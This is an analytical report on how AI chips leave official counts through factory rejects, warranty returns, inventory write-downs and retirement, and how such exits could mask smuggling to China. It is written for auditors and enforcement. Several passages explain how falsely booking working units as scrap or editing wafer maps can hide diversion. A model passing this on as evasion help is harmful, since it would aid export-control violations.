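# Scrap, rework and warranty returns as diversion channels for AI chips

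## What is counted, and how can an AI chip leave the count legitimately?

An AI accelerator is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, built for training or running AI models. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most capable accelerators to China, and governments and researchers have tried to work out how many exist and where they are. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. H100-equivalents express chips of any model as the number of H100s with the same capacity.

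A count of accelerators starts from production or sales figures and subtracts the units that fail a factory test, come back from customers as defective, or go to a recycler after some years of service. Each legitimate reason for removing a unit from the count is an *exit*. Exits matter to anyone who enforces a limit on chips because a unit removed from the records can still exist, and someone who wants to sell a controlled chip secretly can first record it as broken.

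### One accelerator from wafer to retirement

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on outside suppliers for wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging, a strategy it calls "fabless". An accelerator's records therefore begin with those suppliers.

**Wafer.** A foundry prints many copies of the chip design onto a wafer, which is a disc of silicon. Nvidia's foundries include TSMC and Samsung, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The foundry counts the wafers and keeps the record. Wafers that break or drift out of specification leave the count as scrap.

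**Die test.** Each copy of the design on the wafer is a *die*, the piece of silicon that will do the computing. Before cutting the wafer, the foundry or a test contractor tests every die with probes and stores a map of passes and failures. From this stage on, the count is of dies rather than wafers. A wafer holds a few dozen dies of the largest size. The number of good ones depends on the yield (the share that works), which foundries guard closely, so an outsider who knows exactly how many wafers went in still has to guess how many good dies came out.

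**Memory.** Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, which build it on separate production lines. The product is the *high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack*, made of eight or twelve memory dies bonded on top of a base die. One bad layer is enough to reject a whole stack, so bonding losses multiply. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives a simplified calculation in which every bond succeeds 99% of the time. The chance that all bonds succeed is then 0.99⁸, or about 92%, for eight bonds and 0.99¹², or about 89%, for twelve (the paper prints 87%). Real losses rise faster, since small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over many. The memory maker counts stacks and records the rejects.

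**Advanced packaging** joins computing dies and HBM stacks into one package. The memory must sit right beside the computing die because a single HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to reach it. The separate records for computing dies and memory now merge into one, and when a package fails its test, its good parts leave the count along with the bad one. Nvidia includes "final test yield fallout" in the cost of its inventory, so these failures appear in its accounts as part of a larger dollar figure.

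**Module and server.** Contract manufacturers mount the package on a circuit board to make a *module*, then build modules into servers. They count boards and systems, usually by serial number. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet are among the firms that assemble and test Nvidia's final products. Many units that fail at this stage go to *rework*, meaning they are repaired so that they can ship. A unit in rework is still stock and remains in the count. If a factory books it as scrap and later ships it, the factory's records will contain an extra unit.

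**Sale.** Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, but the buyer is often a distributor, server maker or system integrator that resells the product. Nvidia reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere, so its sales records are a poor guide to where the chips are. Governments see the chips themselves only occasionally. For example, US licences from February 2026 for small numbers of H200 accelerators bound for China require an inspection in the United States before shipment. By late April 2026 Nvidia had earned no revenue under them.

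**Use.** The data centre operator now holds the record, normally an asset register. Defective units leave through an *RMA* (return merchandise authorization), the seller's procedure for taking them back and repairing or replacing them. Nvidia offers end-users a limited warranty of one to three years on these terms. A replacement moves one unit backward along the chain and another forward, so whoever keeps the count has to record both. Certain distributors also have a contractual right to return some unsold products, up to a percentage of the previous quarter's shipments. Other customers need Nvidia's approval to return products.

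**Retirement.** The owner takes the unit off its register and stores it, sells it, or hands it to an *IT asset disposition* (ITAD) firm, which collects, wipes, resells, recycles or destroys retired computer equipment. After that, the maker may have no record of the unit. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight argues that the supply chain has to include this end of life. He worries that someone could extract a decommissioned chip's unique identifiers and use them to give a processor a false identity.

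Companies used to follow chips through this chain by sending employees to watch a production run and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering calls that method expensive and open to abuse. It says the method becomes "completely unwieldy" once a product combines dies from several sources, as today's accelerators do. In practice, a count relies on the records of perhaps half a dozen companies, each counting in its own unit.

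### The balance

*Reconciliation* means comparing the numbers that two stages report and explaining the difference. For one stage over one period, the balance is:

units in = units passed on + stock + declared exits + unexplained difference

or, in symbols,

$$I = P + S + E + U$$

*S* is the increase in stock over the period. All the terms have to use the same unit, so if a package holds two computing dies, 40 shipped packages count as 80 dies. The *unexplained difference*, *U*, is what remains: U = I − P − S − E.

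Suppose a packaging plant receives 100 computing dies and puts one into each package. It ships 80 packages, adds 5 to its stock, and rejects 10 that fail the final test. An employee sells the remaining 5 working packages to a smuggler. The plant's records can now take two forms.

| | The 5 sold units appear nowhere | The 5 sold units appear as rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Units in | 100 | 100 |
| Units passed on | 80 | 80 |
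| Added to stock | 5 | 5 |
| Declared exits | 10 | 15 |
| Unexplained difference | 5 | 0 |

The smuggler has five accelerators in both columns. In the left column an auditor finds five units missing and investigates, while in the right column the balance closes. If *D* units are diverted and the records show *F* of them as exits, the unexplained difference, ignoring counting errors, is U = D − F. It is therefore zero both when nothing is stolen and when every stolen unit is recorded as an exit.

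The false entries do leave one trace, in *E*. In the example, the reject rate rises from 10% to 15%, and an auditor who knows the plant's normal rate might notice. How much a thief can take unnoticed depends on how large and steady the genuine flows are.

Memory records can expose some false scrap reports. Each package also contains HBM stacks, so if each holds six, 15 rejected packages should remove 90 stacks from the memory account. If a thief takes bare computing dies and reports them as failed packages, the memory for those packages will still be in stock. This check doesn't catch the theft of complete packages, because the memory account also falls by the right amount.

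A difference above zero doesn't prove theft either, because *U* also includes shipments in transit, late bookings and miscounts. The best-known gap for AI chips involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as an alleged diversion, but it stresses that most allegations on the list remain unproven in court, and its model allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips reached China. The gap is visible only because no one has declared exits to account for it. A claim that 50,000 nearly new processors had broken would convince no one, but a much smaller claim might go unquestioned.

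### Four events that go by the name of scrap

Much of the confusion about how chips leave the count comes from the word "scrapped". People use it for four different events, only one of which destroys the chip.

An *accounting write-down* lowers the value recorded for a chip in the company's accounts. Nvidia writes inventory down to the lower of its cost and its net realizable value (roughly, what the company expects to get for it), and also when it judges goods obsolete or excess. The reduced figure becomes the new cost basis, and Nvidia does not raise it if demand recovers. The write-down does not require moving or altering the chip, which works as well as before.

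A *declaration* is a record by a factory, repair centre or data centre operator that a particular unit is scrap or retired. A count that relies on that party's records then stops including the unit. For its own equipment, Nvidia removes an asset's cost from its books once it has identified the asset for retirement or disposition, which may be well before the asset is moved.

After a *transfer to a recycler*, the recycler may strip the unit for parts or lawfully resell it whole. It may also issue a *certificate of destruction*, a written statement that the listed equipment no longer exists.

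*Irreversible destruction* means shredding or crushing the silicon so thoroughly that it can't be made to compute again. "Declared destroyed" means only that the party that held the unit recorded its destruction, whether or not anyone checked.

Most counts have to subtract a chip when it is declared scrap, because that is when a document appears, although a careful count would wait until the chip is destroyed. Between declaration and destruction, which can be years apart, the chip still exists but is not in anyone's total.

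### Nvidia's H20 write-down

Nvidia's H20 is the best public example of how chips can be written down without disappearing. Nvidia designed the accelerator to fall below the American export limits for China, but on April 9, 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to export the H20 there. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for the quarter that ended on April 27 (Nvidia, 2025). On the May 28 earnings call, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the goods as inventory "that cannot be sold or repurposed" (Fortune, 2025).

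Nvidia's $4.5 billion H20 charge covered both excess inventory and purchase obligations, which are commitments to buy from suppliers. Part of the money therefore related to goods that Nvidia had not yet received, some of which may never have become accelerators. For this reason, the charge does not show that several billion dollars' worth of chips left the market, and dividing it by the price of an H20 would not give the number of chips affected.

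Some of the written-down units were then sold. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), which gives its results for the quarter to July 27, 2025, reports about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer outside China. Those sales allowed Nvidia to release $180 million it had set aside against H20 inventory. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China that quarter, the same quarter in which Huang made his remark.

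The release equals about 4% of the original charge, so the filing is not evidence that most of the stock was sold. It also does not include the number of chips sold. In August 2025 the US government licensed some H20 shipments to China, and Nvidia earned about $60 million under those licences. It is unclear whether those chips came from the written-down stock.

Sales of this kind are routine. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a section of Nvidia's annual report, gives the totals for all products. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia set aside $7.2 billion for inventory and excess purchase obligations, including the $4.5 billion for the H20. It released $1.5 billion in the same year by selling previously reserved inventory and settling obligations with suppliers. A year earlier, the figures were $3.7 billion and $689 million.

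None of this was improper. Accounting rules require a company to consider what its goods are likely to sell for, and in May 2025 the H20 was likely to sell for very little. But written-down chips still exist, so they belong in the balance as stock. An analyst who mistakenly removed the H20s from a list of existing chips that month would have had to put some of them back in August.

### The exits side by side

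The table includes the write-down because it looks like an exit in company accounts. The documents are those an auditor would normally expect to find, though names and formats differ between companies.

| Object | Declaring party | Usual document | What of value remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer spoiled in fabrication | Foundry | Production-lot scrap record | Unfinished dies, usually of little use |
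| Die that fails the wafer test | Foundry or test contractor | Wafer map of passes and failures | A die that may work in part |
| Rejected HBM stack | Memory maker | Stack test record | Memory dies, many of them sound |
| Package that fails the final test | Packaging or test contractor | Final-test and yield report | Whichever computing dies and HBM stacks are not at fault |
| Module or server that fails in assembly | Contract manufacturer | Rework ticket or scrap ticket | A packaged accelerator, often repairable |
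| Written-down inventory (not a true exit) | Seller | Inventory provision in the accounts | A complete unit, often new and working |
| Unsold unit that a distributor sends back | Distributor, with the seller's agreement | Return approval and credit note | A complete new unit |
| Defective unit under warranty | Customer, then the seller's repair centre | RMA record | A module with perhaps one failed part |
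| Retired accelerator | Data centre operator, then the ITAD firm | Asset-register entry, transfer note, certificate of destruction | A unit that may still work, until someone destroys it |

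## How many units leave the count through rejects, returns and retirement?

Companies publish little about how many accelerators leave the count through rejects, returns or retirement. Estimates of rejects rely on an assumed packaging yield, estimates of returns on a few cluster studies and Nvidia's warranty accounts, and estimates of retirement mostly on accounting evidence.

### Losses in packaging and module test

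The most specific figure for the H100 comes from *Sangam* (2025), which proposes a processor that computes inside memory and compares its cost with an H100's. The paper assumes that assembling the H100 package costs $500 and succeeds 97% of the time. It prices the computing die at about $486, the interposer (the layer that wires the die to its memory) at $408, and each of the six HBM stacks at about $1,760. Parts and assembly come to $11,954, which the paper divides by 0.97 to get $12,324 per module. The 3% loss therefore adds about $370 to the cost of each good unit. Memory makes up almost nine-tenths of the value in a failed package.

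The 97% is an input to a cost model, which *Sangam* takes from an earlier source. For its own design, the paper calculates an overall yield of 90%, from 94% for the interposer, 97% for the dies and roughly 99% for the bonding. Manufacturers can test interposers and dies before joining them, so the implied 10% loss probably overstates the share of finished packages they lose, and it serves here as a high case.

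A formula in *CATCH* (2025), a cost-analysis tool for processors built from several dies, shows why the loss is hard to guess from outside:

$$Y = \frac{p^{n}\,q^{m}}{1 + dA}$$

*Y* is the share of packages that survive assembly. Each of the *n* electrical connections works with probability *p*, so *pⁿ* is the chance that all of them work. Likewise, each of the *m* dies is placed correctly with probability *q*. The denominator matters only for hybrid bonding, which joins very clean surfaces directly. A single particle can spoil a large area in this method, so the denominator includes the density of surface defects, *d*, and the bonded area, *A*. For packages that use solder, the denominator equals 1.

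A hypothetical soldered package has seven parts (one computing die and six HBM stacks), each with a 99.9% chance of being placed correctly, and 100,000 connections. If one connection in ten million fails, the yield is about 98%, a loss of 2%. If one in a million fails, the yield is about 90%, a loss of 10%. Only the packaging firm can see the connection failure rate.

Figures for module test are even weaker because Nvidia's accounts don't list final-test failures separately. Many boards that fail at this stage go to rework, so the example at the end of this section assumes no permanent loss there.

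### Faults in running clusters

When an accelerator in a data centre stops working, the operator first tries to fix it in place. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters with thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, which include Nvidia's accelerators). The software running these clusters stops sending new jobs to a faulty server. Depending on the fault, it then tries a software reboot or a power cycle, or hands the server to the vendor. A repaired server has to pass a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours before it returns to service. Only the handoff to the vendor is likely to remove an accelerator from the data centre, so faults will far outnumber returns.

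*Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training jobs, makes a similar distinction. It calls a failure "hardware-operable" if training can resume on the same GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement, and "fatal" otherwise. It cites hardware-operable shares of 22.7% for 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% for a separate study of 256 GPUs. The remaining 77% and 27% are upper limits on the share of failures that require replacement, since many of them may need only a reset.

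Error logs are an even poorer guide to returns. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted logged errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs, treating identical messages from one GPU within five seconds of each other as one error. Errors on NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, came every 6.9 hours on average, or about 1,270 a year, which is more than one per GPU. But a reset or reboot clears these errors, and in 34% of cases the running job finished anyway. When a row of memory goes bad, the chip substitutes a spare row, and Delta's staff do replace GPUs that repeatedly log having no spares left.

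The largest recent fleet is the one in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which despite its title takes its failure data from a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The paper attributes 155 to HBM, 50 to faulty GPU compute, 8 to on-chip memory and 1 to heat or sensors, which makes 214 interruptions from the accelerators themselves. Even if each had ruined a different accelerator, the job would have lost 0.67% of its fleet. The annual rate depends on how long the job ran:

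annual rate = failed units ÷ (fleet × years observed)

Two months would give 4% a year, and six months 1.3%. Both figures overstate replacements, because newer accelerators can confine a memory error so that it crashes the program but leaves the chip usable. Error counts can therefore rise without more chips leaving the rack. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

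*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware failures, reports second-hand that IBM saw much higher hardware failure rates, of 2–5% a month, in its AI infrastructure, and that many failures required vendor repair. That is 24–60% a year, but it isn't clear whether the percentage refers to servers or accelerators. If it refers to servers with eight accelerators, and each failure involves one of the eight, the rate per accelerator is 3–7.5% a year. Even this is probably too high, because some of those failures will have been in disks, fans or network cards.

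Two smaller pieces of evidence are of limited use. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers pre-training on 504 GPUs, and its percentages imply only 17 faults, two of them memory errors. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) is more relevant because it describes a warning system whose confirmed faults go to repair or RMA. The system ran for a month on more than 10,000 GPUs, but the cluster's total number of memory-remapping failures is confidential, so the paper reports how often the alarms were right but not what share of failures they caught.

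| Study | Fleet | Observed | What counts as a failure | Annualized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 1,168 GPUs | 855 days to May 2024 | Logged error | Over 100% for NVLink errors alone |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | About 32,000 GPUs | One recurring training job | Interruption of the job | 1.3% if six months, 4% if two |
| *ReviveMoE*, on IBM | IBM's AI clusters | Monthly rate | Hardware failure, often needing the vendor | 24–60%, or 3–7.5% per accelerator if the rate is per server |
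| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 GPUs | One pre-training effort | Fault with an Nvidia error code | Too few events |
| *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* | Over 10,000 GPUs | One month | Fault confirmed after an alarm | Total confidential |

None of these rates is a measured replacement rate. They also provide little information about the newest products, which may fail more often in their first months. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), but it has only a short record in the field.

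Units can also be away for a long time without being lost. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform that ran on 1,688 to 2,144 early-life accelerators from March to early August 2025. Its operators found that repair time was limited mainly by the schedule of the outside firm that serviced the accelerators. The number of units away at any moment is the number sent out each year multiplied by the repair time in years. If 75,000 units a year go out for a month each, about 6,250 are away at once.

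### What the warranty accounts add

Nvidia doesn't publish how many accelerators customers return, but it publishes how much money it sets aside for warranty claims and how much it uses. The yearly columns below come from Nvidia's annual report, and the last column comes from its quarterly filing for results to July 26, 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Year to Jan 2024 | Year to Jan 2025 | Year to Jan 2026 | Six months to Jul 2026 |
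|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 82 | 306 | 1,290 | 2,807 |
| Additions | 278 | 1,203 | 2,474 | 720 |
| Utilization | 54 | 219 | 957 | 589 |
| Closing balance | 306 | 1,290 | 2,807 | 2,938 |

*Additions* are the warranty costs Nvidia expects to pay. It estimates them when it records a sale, so most of an addition is for failures that have not happened yet. It also adds money when it learns of a specific problem and can estimate the loss. *Utilization* is the amount used to cover claims, many of them for products sold in earlier periods.

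Neither line can be read as a number of units. Nvidia added $870 million to its warranty provision in the quarter to April 2025 (the half-year figure less the following quarter's). It added only $220 million in the next quarter, although revenue rose by 6%. Returns are very unlikely to have fallen by three-quarters in three months. A provision for one known problem would produce that pattern, though the filing doesn't give the reason. The amounts also cover networking equipment and graphics cards, though most of the additions relate to the segment that sells accelerators. Claims also vary in size, since one might require a new module and another only a cable and an hour of labour.

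The accounts can still rule out some combinations. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia's cost of revenue was 25% of $177.8 billion, or about $44.5 billion. The $720 million it added for warranties is 1.6% of that. (In the same half of the previous year, which includes the $870 million quarter, the share was 3.6%.) Let *c* be the cost of an average claim as a fraction of what it costs to make the unit. The share of units that Nvidia expects to come back over the whole warranty is then roughly

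$$f = \frac{1.6\%}{c}$$

If every warranty claim cost as much as a full unit, 1.6% of units would come back, or about 0.5% a year under a three-year warranty. If the average claim cost a tenth as much, 16% would come back.

Nvidia's accounts provide a check on the IBM figures. A return rate of 7.5% a year for three years means 22.5 claims per 100 accelerators, which leaves about 7% of a unit's cost for each claim. For a module that costs $12,324 to make, that is just under $900, enough for many repairs but far short of a replacement. If the IBM rate applied to each accelerator instead, Nvidia would have about $110 to $280 per failure. High fault rates therefore fit the accounts only if most faults never reach Nvidia or are cheap to fix. However, server makers and cloud companies may pay for some repairs themselves, which Nvidia's accounts would not show.

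### Service life and retirement

There is less evidence on when owners retire accelerators than on faults. Nvidia depreciates its own equipment, compute hardware and software over two to seven years. That period reflects expected life, and a company can use a machine for longer or retire it sooner. When certain cloud companies buy its data centre products, Nvidia also agrees to rent computing capacity from them if nobody else does. These commitments typically run for six years, so Nvidia presumably expects the equipment to be worth renting for about that long.

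Removal records exist for at least one older system. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) uses logs of installations, failures and removals, linked by serial number, for 14,344 GPU locations. It studies when operators should replace ageing parts, so it excludes the system's final decommissioning, coordinated warranty refreshes and replacements caused by manufacturing defects. An auditor of chip counts would most want to see those exits. When staff moved a GPU to another slot, the paper follows it only through its first placement, but a count of physical chips would have to follow it to the second.

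Retirement also lags behind sales. If shipments grow by a fraction *g* each year and accelerators last *L* years, the units that retire this year are the ones that shipped *L* years ago, so

$$\frac{\text{retirements this year}}{\text{shipments this year}} = \frac{1}{(1+g)^L}$$

Nvidia's data centre revenue slightly more than doubled in the year to July 2026. If unit shipments also doubled every year, retirements would equal 1/64 (1.6%) of current shipments with a six-year service life, or 1/8 (12.5%) with a three-year life. Assuming that units grow with revenue is a simplification, because prices and models change. When growth stops, the ratio rises towards 100% within one service life, so today's small flow of retired accelerators is a poor guide to the flow in the early 2030s.

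### One million accelerators

Suppose that a manufacturer ships one million accelerators. The low and high cases combine the figures above.

To ship a million units at a 97% yield, the packaging plant has to start about 1,031,000, so it rejects about 31,000. At a 90% yield, it starts about 1,111,000 and rejects about 111,000. Both yields are modelling assumptions.

**Returns.** The low case is 5,000 units, or 0.5% a year, the rate that Nvidia's warranty additions would cover if every claim consumed a whole unit. The high case is 75,000 units, or 7.5%, the upper IBM rate if it is read as a per-server figure. Both limits are rough, because only the seller and its customers know the actual number.

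If accelerators last seven years, the top of Nvidia's depreciation range, an average of 143,000 units retire each year. If owners retired them as soon as a three-year warranty ran out, the average would be 333,000. These are the least certain figures because they are based on depreciation periods and warranty terms.

The last two columns show how large a 5% diversion from each flow would be, first in accelerators and then in eight-accelerator servers.

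| Exit | Units leaving in a year | 5% diverted | 8-accelerator servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected packages | 31,000–111,000 | 1,550–5,550 | 194–694 |
| Returns | 5,000–75,000 | 250–3,750 | 31–469 |
| Retirement, average year | 143,000–333,000 | 7,150–16,650 | 894–2,081 |
| Total | 179,000–519,000 | 8,950–25,950 | 1,119–3,244 |

Retirement accounts for most of the total, but owners will retire almost none of the million accelerators in the first year. Without retirement, diverting 5% of the units would yield 1,800–9,300 accelerators, or 225–1,163 servers. The reject row also overstates what a smuggler could use, because a package that really failed its test is not a working accelerator. Even the high total is small compared with the 290,000 H100-equivalents at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China, although the number diverted grows in proportion to shipments.

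The wide ranges are a bigger problem for an auditor than the 5% diversion. The high case for returns exceeds the low case by 70,000 units, about nineteen times the 3,750 that a 5% diversion would take from the high case. An auditor who knows only that the normal return rate lies between 0.5% and 7.5% could not tell a year with many real faults from a year with few faults and tens of thousands of false returns.

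## Can a failed die or a rejected memory stack still be used?

A part that fails a factory test has missed at least one limit its maker sets for a particular product. Some rejects don't work at all, while others compute correctly but too slowly, or work except for one area of the silicon. A reject with working parts can be worth money, whether it is a finished package or an unpackaged die or memory stack.

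### What a failed test means for a die

The probe test on the wafer first checks each die for short circuits, broken connections and leaking current. It then feeds patterns of ones and zeros through the logic and compares the output with the correct answer, while circuits on the die write to its internal memory and read it back. Finally, it measures speed and power. The test assigns each die to a numbered *bin*, which shows how the die failed or which product it can become.

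A die is unusable if it has a short between its power supply and ground, or a fault in circuitry that every calculation passes through. But much of an accelerator's area consists of copies of the same block, and designers expect some copies to fail. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 identical processing blocks. The version for large servers uses 132 and the plug-in card uses 114. A die with ten bad blocks can therefore be sold at full price as the server version, and one with twenty-five can still be used in the plug-in card.

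A standard formula gives a sense of how many dies these spare blocks rescue. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is

$$e^{-AD}$$

The H100's die measures 8.14 square centimetres. At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the chance that a die has no defects is e^−0.814, or 44%. If repeated blocks take up half the area and there are always enough spares to replace the defective ones, only defects in the other half matter, and the share of usable dies rises to e^−0.407, or 67%. Out of 100 dies, 44 would be flawless, 23 flawed but saleable, and 33 rejects.

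Even some of those 33 would compute, because the defect may affect only one memory interface or one of the links to neighbouring accelerators. A die with no defect can also fail testing because it is too slow or draws too much power. Such a die would run at a lower clock speed or with better cooling, and a buyer who can't get licensed chips might accept either.

Makers sometimes switch off working blocks to fill orders for a cheaper product. In 2009, buyers of AMD's dual-core and triple-core Phenom II processors discovered that some motherboards could turn the disabled cores back on, and many of those cores ran without trouble. Fuses, tiny on-chip elements that the maker can alter once and not change back, make it much harder to re-enable blocks. They typically store the die's identity (production lot, wafer and position), the list of disabled blocks and the voltage the die needs. Makers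 write fuses at different stages. If a maker writes the identity only after a die passes testing, a reject has none, so an inspector can't match it to its entry in the wafer map.

After a wafer is sawn, the dies sit on a sticky film, and a machine uses the wafer map to pick up the good ones and leave the rest. Older factories marked each bad die with a dot of ink, but today good and bad dies usually look the same. Someone who changes an entry in the map can therefore leave a working die among the scrap. To catch this, an auditor needs both the tester's original results and the map that the picking machine used.

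Making an accelerator from a bare Nvidia die also requires an interposer that matches its contacts, HBM, a packaging plant, a circuit board, and firmware that carries Nvidia's digital signature. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend accelerators, could meet most of these needs because it was using dies of its own design. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei got around sanctions by buying TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. The wafers supplied 2.9 million working dies, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million of the newer 910Cs, which use two dies each. A thief with a tray of rejected Nvidia dies would have neither the matching parts nor the firmware, and a chipmaker could block even a well-equipped buyer by keeping every die locked until it passes its test.

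### Rejected memory stacks

HBM has to pass more tests than a computing die. The memory maker tests each memory wafer before stacking, usually both hot and cold, and replaces faulty rows and columns with spares. It also tests the base dies. After bonding, it checks the vertical connections through the stack and switches from faulty ones to spares where it can. It then runs the stack hot to bring out early failures, and measures its speed. A stack that passes is called a *known good stacked die*, and packaging plants expect to receive only these.

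A rejected stack is most useful when its only fault is that it misses its speed target. HBM3E transfers data over 1,024 lines, so at a target of 9.2 gigabits per second per line, its bandwidth is about 1,178 gigabytes per second. A stack that runs reliably only at 6.4 gigabits per second per line still delivers 819 gigabytes per second, or 70% of the target. A fully working stack of Samsung's HBM2E, which is two generations older, delivers about 410. The slow HBM3E stack is therefore twice as fast, although it won't fit an accelerator designed for HBM2E.

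Lost capacity is harder to work around. A dead layer in a 36-gigabyte, twelve-layer stack removes 3 gigabytes, and the rest is usable only if the memory controller can skip the gap. Power and data reach the upper layers through the lower ones, so a broken bond near the top may disable one layer, while the same break near the base may disable most of the stack. Stacks that fail the hot test may work perfectly when sold but stop working within weeks.

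If every bond is 99% likely to succeed, as in the simplified calculation given earlier, about 128,000 twelve-layer stacks are rejected for every million good ones. The calculation counts only bond faults, so most of these rejects would be poor candidates for reuse. Only the memory makers know how many stacks merely miss their speed target.

### Good parts in a failed package

Advanced packaging creates new ways for chips to fail. In CoWoS, the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's accelerators, chips are mounted on an interposer, which is then attached to a substrate, according to SemiAnalysis. The interposer can crack, the assembly can warp as it cools, and bonding can damage a memory stack that passed its own test. Patterson (2026), in *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say*, cites a Counterpoint Research report that lists yield risk and "high scrap costs" among the drawbacks.

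Those costs are high because the good parts are scrapped with the bad one. If one of an H100's six memory stacks is dead, the other five and the computing die account for about $9,290, or 78%, of the $11,954 that *Sangam* assumes for the package.

Dies and memory stacks are difficult to remove once packaged. Packaging plants fill the gaps under the dies with epoxy and often mould more of it around them, so parts don't come off cleanly, and the thin memory stacks can crack or warp. Plants normally scrap the whole package, but the maker can instead switch off the faulty part and sell the package as a lesser product. Nvidia's A100 has room for six memory stacks and uses five, so accelerators can run with one memory site idle. Anyone else doing this would need firmware that accepts the reduced configuration.

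Chinese workshops already remove components from finished boards in volume, which is much easier than taking a package apart. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes technicians moving graphics processors and GDDR7 memory from new gaming cards to boards that suit servers, and guesses that they convert thousands of cards a day. This trade shows that there are skilled workers and willing buyers, but it doesn't show that HBM can be recovered from a failed accelerator, because GDDR7 chips come in their own packages, with solder joints meant for a circuit board.

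### Legitimate outlets for off-grade memory and samples

It is normal and legal to sell ordinary memory chips that fail their maker's top grade. Micron, for example, sells lower-grade chips under the SpecTek name. Dealers also trade chips labelled "eTT" ("effectively tested"), which have gone through less testing and cost less than the maker's standard product. Module makers sort the chips themselves and use them in cheap memory sticks and other undemanding products.

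HBM has no comparable open market, because it works only beside a processor designed for it and makers sell most of it under contract to a few customers. A maker can offer a slower stack to a customer with lower requirements. It can also supply non-working stacks to a packaging plant for practising assembly and checking for warping, and it scraps the rest. An auditor should expect to see all three destinations in a memory maker's records and ask for a named recipient for the first two.

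A maker that loses one market for a product can also sell it in another. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) says that Samsung failed to get its HBM into the supply chain for Western accelerators and sold it to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. These stacks were new and working.

Chips can also leave their maker's control as engineering samples. Before a chip goes on sale, its maker lends early units to server companies, software developers and large customers to help them prepare their own products. Intel treats its samples as its own property and forbids their resale, but they regularly appear on eBay. Early samples may have bugs, run slowly or need a special driver, while late ones, called qualification samples, are close to the finished product.

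A loaned sample appears in production records but not in revenue, so a count based on sales misses it. When the loan ends, the borrower should return the sample or destroy it and confirm the destruction in writing. If the borrower falsely confirms destruction and keeps the chip, no total includes that working accelerator. Makers don't publish how many accelerator samples they lend, but the number is presumably very small compared with production.

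### The CoAsia and Faraday case

The best-documented allegation about recovered HBM involves working memory that left Taiwan inside a package. On December 2, 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on exports of HBM to China, with full compliance due on December 31. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues alleged that Samsung's HBM2E was still reaching China through the following steps:

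1. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's sole HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied the stacks to Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others.
2. Faraday had SPIL, a packaging company, put the memory in a package with a cheap logic die made on an old 16-nanometre process.
3. Faraday shipped the package to China.
4. Chinese companies removed the memory for reuse and had no need of the logic die.

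SemiAnalysis called the shipments "technically allowed". The rule covered bare HBM, whereas a package containing a processor only had to stay below the limits on computing performance. SemiAnalysis also believed that the packages used unusually weak solder so that the memory would come off easily, but it presented this as opinion and showed no test of a package. Its other evidence was that CoAsia's revenue rose sharply in 2025, just after the controls took effect. That increase could also have come from other sales, and the article gives no shipping records or number of stacks.

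Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." The TechRadar article includes no reply from CoAsia or SPIL. No regulator appears to have published a finding for or against any of the companies.

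Faraday advertised some of the business that SemiAnalysis described. In September 2024, before the controls existed, it launched an advanced packaging platform that promised customers a steady supply of interposers and HBM (Faraday, 2024). A Taiwanese firm that put Samsung memory into other companies' packages was therefore doing nothing unusual. The suspicious part is the alleged combination of expensive memory with a processor too weak to need it.

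It is also unclear whether the packages were as lawful as SemiAnalysis said. The BIS rule, as quoted by TechRadar, exempts a package from the HBM limit only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". A regulator could argue that a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory fails that condition. BIS doesn't seem to have tested the argument in public.

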